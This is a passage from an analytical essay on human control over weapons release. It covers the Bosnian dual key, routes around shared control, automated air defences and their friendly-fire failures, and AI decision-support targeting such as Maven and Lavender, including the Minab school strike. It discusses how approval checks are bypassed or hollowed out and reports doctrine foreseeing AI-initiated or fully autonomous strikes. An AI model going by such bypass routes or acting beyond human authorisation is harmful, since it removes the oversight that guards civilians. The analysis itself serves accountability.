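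NATO's governing council approved the dual key on 9 August 1993, when Bosnian Serb forces were about to cut the last road out of Sarajevo. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN Force Commander and NATO's southern commander both had to agree to an air strike, and each needed authority from his own organisation. By May 1994, strikes also needed authorisation from the Secretary-General's special representative, Lord Henley told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1994). The representative, Yasushi Akashi, was a civilian.

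NATO wanted to use the threat of bombing to make the Serbs lift the siege. UN officials feared reprisals against their own people, who were far easier for the Serbs to reach than pilots were. Boutros-Ghali therefore insisted on separating close air support from air strikes. Close air support was a limited, defensive measure to protect peacekeepers under immediate attack. Air strikes were offensive and could hit targets far from the fighting for a wider military or political purpose.

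A request for close air support went from the battalion under fire through its sector headquarters to Sarajevo and then Zagreb before anyone asked NATO to attack. UNPROFOR first used this procedure in March 1994, after shells from a Serb tank landed near French positions at Bihac. Approval took so long that no aircraft attacked.

A month later, at Gorazde, the difference between the two kinds of attack became less clear. UNPROFOR's commander held that a Serb assault on government troops defending the edge of the safe area was not an attack on the safe area itself. When Serb guns kept firing into the town on 10 April, he asked for close air support. Bad weather hid the tanks, so UNPROFOR gave the pilots an artillery command post to bomb instead. The action was still officially close air support, but to the Serbs it looked more like part of a campaign to stop their advance. The same commander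 had told the Bosnian government that only the Security Council could change the mandate to allow strategic air strikes. Calling the bombing close air support allowed the UN and NATO to carry out an attack that partly served the wider purpose of such strikes.

The shelling stopped, resumed the next day, and stopped again after a second air attack. On 14 April the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

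They did so again on a larger scale in May 1995. After the Serbs removed heavy guns from UN collection points and ignored an ultimatum, Akashi authorised air strikes on ammunition bunkers near the Serb headquarters at Pale. The Serbs retaliated by shelling Tuzla, where one round killed 71 people. Akashi authorised more strikes the next day. By that afternoon the Serbs had captured or trapped over 400 UN personnel, and Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets. Akashi then instructed UNPROFOR that, for the time being, the safety of its personnel took priority over carrying out its mandate.

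### Srebrenica, July 1995

The last hostages went free on 18 June. On 6 July Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, which a Dutch battalion was supposed to protect, and a tank fired directly at one of the battalion's observation posts. Early that afternoon the Dutch commander asked for close air support. His sector headquarters approved the request and passed it to Sarajevo, where UNPROFOR's chief of staff discouraged it because he thought it did not meet the Force Commander's rule that air power was a last resort. Senior staff in Zagreb apparently agreed. According to the United Nations, these officers were all Dutch, so it is hard to blame the refusal on foreign officers' indifference to the men at the post.

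The Serbs attacked the post again on 8 July. The battalion commander asked again, and the chief of staff again discouraged him and suggested withdrawing the crew. Serb soldiers took the post that afternoon.

On the same day, Boutros-Ghali met in Geneva with Akashi, the Force Commander and UNPROFOR's commander, and nobody at the meeting mentioned the attack. When they learned the next morning how serious it was, Akashi delegated his authority over close air support to the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier. An aide confirmed that Zagreb had received no request. The United Nations calls this "technically true", since Sarajevo had turned the requests down. The officials who held the UN's key had never been formally asked by their subordinates to use it.

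That evening Akashi and Janvier ordered the Dutch to block the road south of the town and warned the Serbs that NATO would attack if they fired on the blocking position. A written request for air support, with targets, had by then reached Zagreb. But the Serbs tried to go around the Dutch, and the United Nations thinks the warning may have given them the impression that aircraft would protect only peacekeepers. The Serbs may therefore have learned what they could safely do from a rule meant to limit the use of force. The Dutch commander had also changed his mind and now thought air support was unworkable, because the Serbs had artillery to the north and could respond with a bombardment.

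On 10 July the Serbs ignored the warning, and the UN put off using the aircraft. Some witnesses say the Dutch asked for them again that morning. Annan's investigators found no written record and could not establish who, if anyone, had refused. In New York an official briefed the Security Council without mentioning the requests of 6 to 8 July, which nobody in the Secretariat seems to have known about. Aircraft attacked on 11 July, but the town fell the same day, and over the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys.

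### Moving the key

Western governments met in London later that month and agreed to defend Gorazde, another safe area, from the air. They disagreed publicly about whether they had changed the dual key. Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that they would respect the established procedures. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), an American spokesman insisted that they had streamlined the procedures so that Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, the UNPROFOR commander, and Admiral Leighton Smith of NATO would decide jointly.

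Boutros-Ghali answered in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 July 1995 from the Secretary-General* (1995) that the dual-key arrangements "remain in place". But he delegated the UN's authority over air strikes to Janvier with immediate effect. Akashi delegated authority over close air support to Janvier too, who could pass it on to UNPROFOR's commander. The Americans had therefore got a soldier in place of a civilian, though Janvier, who now held the authority over air strikes, was the more cautious of the two UN generals. The Los Angeles Times' *Top NATO Target* (1995) described the change as removing the civilian officials who had frustrated earlier attempts to use air power.

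NATO still needed the UN's consent to bomb, but it no longer needed Akashi's agreement. Nobody hid this change from him or from the Security Council, to which Boutros-Ghali addressed the letter. After another attack on a Sarajevo market in late August, NATO began Operation Deliberate Force, an air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs that continued, with a pause, into September.

### Did the second key cost lives or save them?

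Critics of the dual key hold that the UN's veto blocked force that would have saved the safe areas. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) reported that former officials and other participants at a conference in The Hague agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister in 1995, said there that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas but that nobody systematically threatened to use it before August 1995. RFE/RL reported that David Harland, a UN official who served in Bosnia, argued that the neglect of air power was, on the face of it, a major cause of the town's fall and the massacre, and that he blamed the UN's command structure.

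The best evidence for this view is about Serb intentions. Documents that the United Nations obtained from Serb sources suggest that the attack at first had limited aims and that commanders decided to take the whole enclave only after advancing with unexpected ease. Serb officials said the same and added that they went on to the town once they judged that UNPROFOR could not or would not stop them. The officials had reason to present the conquest as unplanned, but the documents support their account. If that account is right, a prompt air attack on 6 or 8 July might have changed the outcome.

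The argument for the second key is that it protected peacekeepers from reprisals. The hostage-taking of 1994 and 1995 shows that the danger was real, and the deaths in Tuzla show that civilians were at risk too. Any estimate of the lives that bombing might have saved should also account for deaths from reprisals.

But the veto protected peacekeepers poorly. By the evening of 9 July the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers, although no aircraft had attacked. According to papers in the National Security Archive, Rupert Smith argued that the Serbs took hostages to prevent air strikes as well as to retaliate for them. On that view, withholding air strikes rewarded hostage-taking. Moving the peacekeepers out of reach would have protected them, and Smith was already trying to get as many as possible out of Serb-held territory. In his July letter, Boutros-Ghali likewise told Akashi to make UN personnel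 less vulnerable to hostage-taking.

The defence is persuasive for May 1995, when air strikes led directly to the capture of hundreds of peacekeepers. The critics have the better case for July, but they partly misplace the blame. The battalion's requests of 6 and 8 July failed within the UN's own chain of command, where officers applied a strict rule and rejected them without referring them to the person authorised to decide. NATO never had the chance to agree, so disagreement between the two organisations was not the cause. Deliberate Force later went ahead with both keys still in place, which shows that a two-key system need not prevent action. Moving one of the keys does not fully explain this, because Srebrenica had also changed governments' minds and fewer peacekeepers were exposed.

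### Withholding what the other party needs

A party with no key, or only one of two, can also block an attack by withholding something the other side cannot replace. The usual bypass results in a release rather than a veto.

NATO got round its shared control with UNPROFOR at Gorazde. On 16 April 1994 UNPROFOR asked for another attack on Serb tanks, and a Serb missile shot down one of the aircraft. NATO officers complained that UNPROFOR had made the pilot fly over the target several times to confirm that the tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander then told UNPROFOR that he would approve no more attacks on tactical targets, only on strategic ones. UNPROFOR could therefore no longer get the limited air protection it wanted, only the kind of air power it feared most. That evening the Serbs agreed to a ceasefire and the release of hostages in return for an end to air patrols over the town.

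Press reports in 2025 described a comparable American power over Ukraine, saying that Washington reviewed Ukrainian long-range strikes that relied on American missiles or targeting data. Ukraine had the launchers, the crews and the legal authority to order an attack, and no American had to unlock the missiles at the launch site. But if Washington refused, Ukraine might lack the targeting data it needed. The obvious pressure on Washington was fear of escalation with Russia. Ukraine knew about any refusal because it had to ask, and it could avoid the review only by using its own weapons and data. Newspaper reports are weaker evidence than the declassified files on Bosnia, and they do not establish how often the review stopped a strike. Still, the case shows that whoever supplies an indispensable part may have a say in weapons release that does not appear in any diagram of the launch system.

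### Who ordered the bypass

| Route | Case | Whose consent dropped out | Who ordered or accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | NATO bases, 1960 | American custodians, potentially | American and NATO authorities |
| Advance delegation | Eisenhower's instructions, 1959 | The President, at the time of firing | The President |
| Control in form only | Minuteman before 1977, disputed | Higher headquarters | Strategic Air Command, if Blair is right |
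| Relabelled action | Gorazde, April 1994 | Whoever would have had to approve a wider air strike | UNPROFOR and NATO commanders |
| New key holder | Bosnia, July 1995 | The UN's civilian representative | The UN Secretary-General |
| Withheld support | Gorazde, 1994; Ukraine, 2025 | Nobody, since the result is a veto | NATO's southern commander; reportedly Washington |

In all six cases, people in authority ordered the route around shared control or accepted it, although for Minuteman that depends on Blair's account. None involved a lone officer who defeated a lock. Most of the routes seem to have been lawful. Eisenhower and Boutros-Ghali had the right to delegate the authority they handed to others. The clearest legal doubt concerns the NATO bases, where the Joint Committee questioned whether the alert procedures complied with American law. Declassified files and official inquiries are more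 likely to record policies than private misconduct, so these cases probably overstate how often people in authority are behind a bypass. But locks and two-person rules mainly guard against a lone officer and do little to stop a superior who can change the procedure.

The pressure was usually about time. Planners in the 1950s and 1960s feared that consent would come too late or not at all, so they arranged long before any crisis to act without it. At Srebrenica, consent came too late, and two weeks afterwards the Secretary-General shortened the UN's chain of approval.

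The cases differ most in what the bypassed party knew. Akashi knew that he had lost his veto over air strikes, and Eisenhower had himself signed away his authority. Congress and, on Blair's account, the defence secretary believed the checks were stronger than they were. Congress found out by sending inspectors to the bases. The public learned of the all-zero codes because Blair, a former launch officer, described them.

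## How do automated air defences get human consent in seconds?

The crew of a warship may have less than half a minute between detecting a missile and being hit by it, which is too little time to send a request far up the chain of command. Armed forces therefore make much of the decision to fire in advance. They write rules for firing, enter some of them into a computer, and leave the operator a short interval to approve or stop a shot.

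### Consent before the missile appears

Commanders make part of the decision in advance, through orders. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) that a captain did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect his ship.

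American air defence units also work under a weapons control status, which a commander can change as the situation changes. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including aircraft they cannot identify.

Crews program other rules into the weapon system itself. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a long-range radar to computers and missile launchers. Its crew enters "doctrine", a set of conditions such as speed, height and direction, which determines what the computers do with a track (the running record of one object's position and movement). In the more manual settings, an operator must act before a missile leaves the ship, while in the most automatic one, the system fires at any track that fits the doctrine unless somebody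 stops it. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun, defends against missiles that have got past all other defences. It can search, track, evaluate and fire without further human action, or it can stop before firing and wait for an operator.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed the US Army's efforts to fit Patriot, its ground-based air defence system, to the people who operate it. The Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s as a weapon against aircraft and later used it mainly against ballistic missiles. As developers added automation to cope with harder threats, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but the Army did not change its training or procedures to match.

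A crew that selects an automatic mode consents in advance to every engagement that fits the rules, including ones that nobody imagined. The operator can still correct a wrong identification before the system acts on it, or stop the shot. Under the American order "cease fire", air defence crews stop shooting but keep tracking, and missiles already in the air may continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which crews must also stop missiles in flight from reaching the target, if technically possible. Aegis ships also have a fire-inhibit switch that blocks all missile launches.

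### Battle-short

Military equipment has interlocks that shut it down to protect the hardware or the people working on it, for instance when a cabinet overheats. A battle-short switch bypasses some of these interlocks so that the equipment keeps running in combat. If a radar shuts down during a missile attack, this may protect its transmitter but lead to the loss of the ship. With battle-short on, the crew risks burnt-out equipment, and perhaps fire or injury, for a better chance of surviving the attack.

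The battle-short switch overrides a protective shutdown, but the crew still needs the same authority to engage the same targets. It is easier to defend than a general power to override a system whenever it blocks an action, because its purpose is narrow and designers stated it beforehand. It would be much harder to defend if it also bypassed the interlocks that prevent an accidental launch, or if crews left it on after the fighting.

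### An illustrative time budget

Suppose that a missile appears 25 km from a ship and flies straight at it at 900 metres per second. These figures are invented, as are those for the defence. The missile will arrive in

25,000 ÷ 900 = 27.8 seconds.

If the system needs 8 seconds to form a reliable track and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has

27.8 − 8 − 10 = 9.8 seconds

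to decide. In that time somebody must notice the track, check whether it might be a friendly aircraft, tell the captain and hear the answer. The result is very sensitive to the distance at which the missile appears and to its speed:

| Missile appears at | Speed | Time to impact | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 900 m/s | 55.6 s | 37.6 s |
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83.3 s | 65.3 s |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 27.8 s | 9.8 s |
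| 15 km | 900 m/s | 16.7 s | None (1.3 s too late) |

If the system fires as soon as it has a track, the interceptor meets the missile 18 seconds after the missile appeared, when it is still 8.8 km away. If the crew uses the full 9.8 seconds to decide, the two meet at the ship, which is too late to help and leaves no time for a second shot. If four missiles arrive together, an operator who must approve each shot separately has about 2.5 seconds for each. A missile at this speed crosses the entire range of a 2 km gun in 2.2 seconds, so a person has to consent to the gun's firing in advance.

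Moving from consent to veto also changes when the operator can act. If the system fires as soon as it can, the operator has only the first 8 seconds to object before launch, while the track is still forming and there is little to judge. The operator has up to 10 more seconds after launch if the interceptor can still be stopped.

Three American inquiries examined how crews used the time they had. In these cases, a machine misidentified an aircraft, a crew trusted information it should have checked, or someone with the power to stop the firing did not do so in time. These failures overlapped but call for different remedies.

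### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Hawley, the system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

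Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this fault in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the fault but never tested whether operators could.

The crews were badly placed to do so. At the control station they saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Hawley found a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question", and training built on routine drills. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else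 in the air had weakened. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley attributes the losses partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but he does not mainly blame the operators, who did what the Army had taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, also looked beyond the crews. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF), the system that identifies friendly aircraft by coded radio signals, had performed very poorly. Earlier exercises had revealed this, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries also lacked dependable information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone".

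The board also criticised the operating method as unsuited to the war. A largely automatic protocol makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq saw only nine missile engagements in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The two friendly aircraft shot down amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, but 18 per cent of the eleven occasions on which American crews fired. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft can mean that a large share of shots are fired at friendly aircraft.

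The board recommended more operator control, better identification and safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army found this hard to do. It tested new software and a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which would give the decision to fire to a larger team than the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley, whose colleagues observed the test, reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions leading to them were still far too frequent. The new centre also had to show that it could make better decisions without taking too long.

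Friendly aircraft and incoming missiles were again in the air together over Kuwait in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) reported a US Central Command statement that Kuwaiti forces had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement did not name the weapon or its operating mode, and the command was still investigating the cause, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

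### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The radar data were correct, and a person decided to fire.

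The wrong identity came from an IFF check. An operator received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was not transmitting it. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had set the equipment to interrogate aircraft around the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The code appeared only once, but the air defence team remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

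A petty officer then repeatedly reported, eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who expects an attack misperceives or rejects information that does not fit. Three others on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently.

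The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers relied on this officer because Rogers himself was occupied with the gunboats and a fouled gun. Rogers practised "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects. This resembles on-the-loop control of a machine and has the same weakness, which is that a busy commander may not object in time.

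Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of the threat about four minutes before that decision, and General George Crist of US Central Command estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, and his adviser urged him to, but he held off because the ship had detected no matching electronic emissions. He gave the order when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

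Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had been decisive. He argued that the F-14 label had not been critical either, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe's argument makes the advance rules look worse, because the task force's internal directives told crews to label "all" tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner on a regular route began under suspicion. Crist ordered a correction.

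Crowe cleared Rogers of culpable conduct and held Iran principally responsible, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The crew had to judge that themselves, and the system did not make it easy. Crowe recommended that engineers look at showing on the large shared screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. The false picture had also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account, in which the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, with the investigators' finding that it was climbing inside it.

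### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first aircraft ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

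Others in the strike group had the power to stop the engagement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had taken for a Houthi cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship fired its second missile about a minute after the first, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, calls to cease fire did go out, but people on the ship ignored them or did not hear them.

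The causes began hours or weeks before the Gettysburg fired. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and the crew on watch did not know it was not working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and had restored it only shortly before firing. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group it was supposed to defend.

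The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Navy had removed the captain from command in January 2025. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates who are willing to challenge a mistake. It is incomplete because it leaves out the technical faults, including failures in the equipment meant to tell friend from enemy (IFF). A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and another said that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies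 since the incident.

### Can a ship afford to wait?

The argument for automatic fire is that a crew that waits for certainty may lose the ship. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf on the grounds that Iran could launch its Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a few minutes' notice and that their flight time was "a matter of seconds". Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire had also left American sailors only seconds to decide. The Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

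This is good evidence that automated defences can work, but weaker evidence that human approval would have made them fail. Nobody knows how many of the nine missiles the crews would have missed if they had taken longer. The Stark is also an imperfect example, because its captain already had authority to defend the ship and his crew recognised the attack too late.

A rough calculation shows why captains lean towards firing. Let A be the number of people who would die if the ship shot down a harmless aircraft, and S the number who would die if it failed to stop a real attack. Counting only lives, and assuming that firing always works, the captain should fire when the probability of a real attack is greater than

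A ÷ (A + S).

If S is 37, the number killed on the Stark, the threshold for a friendly fighter with two people aboard is 2 ÷ 39, or about 5 per cent. For an airliner carrying 290, it is 290 ÷ 327, or about 89 per cent. The law of war does not reduce to such a count, but the difference means that a rule suited to airspace with only military aircraft can be badly wrong on an airline route. This is a strong objection to Crowe's view that Rogers had to treat an unidentified aircraft just as he would an F-14.

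Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent these losses either. On both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, a captain decided to fire. A few more seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to find a new fact, such as the altitude on the readout or the IFF failure. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars, when crews could not simply choose automatic fire for one and manual fire for the other. Its proposed safe return corridors would move some identification work to before the attack, when there is time for it. But a corridor protects a returning aircraft only if the defending crew knows the corridor is in use, and the Gettysburg's crew thought that all the aircraft had landed.

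## Does approving an AI's recommendation count as human authorisation?

Staff who plan strikes on buildings and vehicles usually have more time than air defence crews, who must respond to a missile already on its way. Many of these planners now use a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not release weapons. An officer with the authority to approve a strike formally authorises it when he approves the system's recommendation. American targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they used, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. But people want a human to authorise strikes largely because they expect a human to catch mistakes, and an approval doesn't show that anyone looked for them.

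### From building a case to judging one

Without decision-support software, staff build the case for a target piece by piece, as in the example of the mobile missile launcher. By the time the request reaches a commander, several people know where the evidence is weak. A decision-support system does much of the searching and comparing, then presents a candidate target with the evidence attached for the approver to accept or reject. This is quicker, but gaps in the evidence are harder to see, because a record that the software never searched does not appear on the screen.

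An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical case in which an ally's model recommends a target to an Australian commander with 0.94 confidence. He has 90 seconds to decide, and his legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The ally's intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours recording who comes and goes at the target, and when, but the commander has met none of them. He asks his lawyer whether Australian or allied standards apply, puts one question to the ally's intelligence cell, and authorises the strike, which goes well. The article criticises the lack of a procedure in published Australian doctrine, which meant he had to invent one.

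The score of 0.94 is less reassuring than it looks. If it is well calibrated, six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong. The target is one of seven on that night's list. If all seven had the same score and their errors were independent, the probability of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.94⁷ = 0.35.

A score also reflects only the data available to the model. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after it has become a clinic, the model can misidentify it with a high confidence score, and the commander cannot detect the error from the score.

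### Maven

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users coordinate operations from targeting to command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the two thousand presumably did work unrelated to checking targets, but twenty people still have far fewer chances to notice an error.

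US Central Command used Maven extensively during the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that the system was generating and prioritising targets, and a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that humans kept the final say over what to attack and when. Both accounts can be true, because people can approve a list that software has drawn up and ranked.

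### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The best-known claim about how briefly people check such recommendations concerns Israeli targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military relied heavily on target lists generated by AI. One system, Lavender, searched data for suspected combatants, and another, Gospel, recommended places to bomb. Personnel reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. Other disputed figures are a list of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 per cent, which together would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

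The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

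Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. Even if the 20-second figure is right, its significance depends on how much human review came before. A final 20-second check might be adequate if analysts had already spent days on a person's file, but if the name had come straight from the software, those 20 seconds were the only human review.

If the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is right, the important decision is made by whoever sets the confidence threshold for targets, rather than by the officer who approves them. That person decides how many people go on the list and roughly how many of them are there by mistake. This is close to delegating in advance, because one choice settles many later cases. A careful officer at the end of the process can correct some of the errors but cannot easily see that the threshold was too low.

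### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

The most authoritative published findings come from the September 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, summarised in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It found no evidence of military use of the school. The Americans had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander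 was there, but did not adequately verify it. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the United States directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". These findings concern the failure to verify intelligence and do not depend on what software the planners used.

The Pentagon's own investigation began in March. Officials involved in it told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released it. Advisers to the defence secretary intend to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Its contents are therefore known only from anonymous officials. The Straits Times and The New Indian Express both attribute the main findings to Bloomberg News, so the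 similar accounts in several newspapers do not independently confirm them.

The officials described several failures that added up:

- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.
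- One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, Bloomberg reported, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This left less time to finalise each target.
- The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.
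- Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why.

Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality, but said that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. The staff and the supplier may therefore each have thought that checking for old intelligence was the other's job.

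In April, Küsters and Conradie (2026) wrote in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, Anthropic's language model integrated into Maven, had identified the school as a target. The officials' later account does not support that. They traced the error to an old classification that was entered into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school was then among the targets recommended for the first day. No one has shown that an AI system chose the school independently, and it is not publicly known whether an AI model ranked the school, whether a language model handled its file, or what the people who approved the target saw on their screens and how long they looked.

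Researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Much of the public argument has been about whether an AI picked the school, which would make the approval an error of commission. But the officials said staff expected a warning, which would make it an error of omission. Requiring people to approve every recommendation would not have prevented this error, because people apparently did approve the target and took the lack of a warning as a good sign.

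### The doctrine revised in April 2026

Weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish the new version. The latest public edition is still the one from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's account.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that serious moral and legal dilemmas call for clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not provide. An appendix adds that automation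 does not replace human thinking.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The statement and the doctrine do not strictly contradict each other, because the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The phrase "critical operational decisions" also leaves room for less critical ones to go ahead without approval. Much depends on what counts as an action. If the AI starts moving a surveillance drone while a person watches, nobody has delegated a decision to attack, but if it starts an engagement, the person is only on the loop. Bloomberg's account does not establish which kind of action the chapter covers, but the reference to completely autonomous systems suggests that it is not limited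 to drones and sensors.

### What experiments have measured

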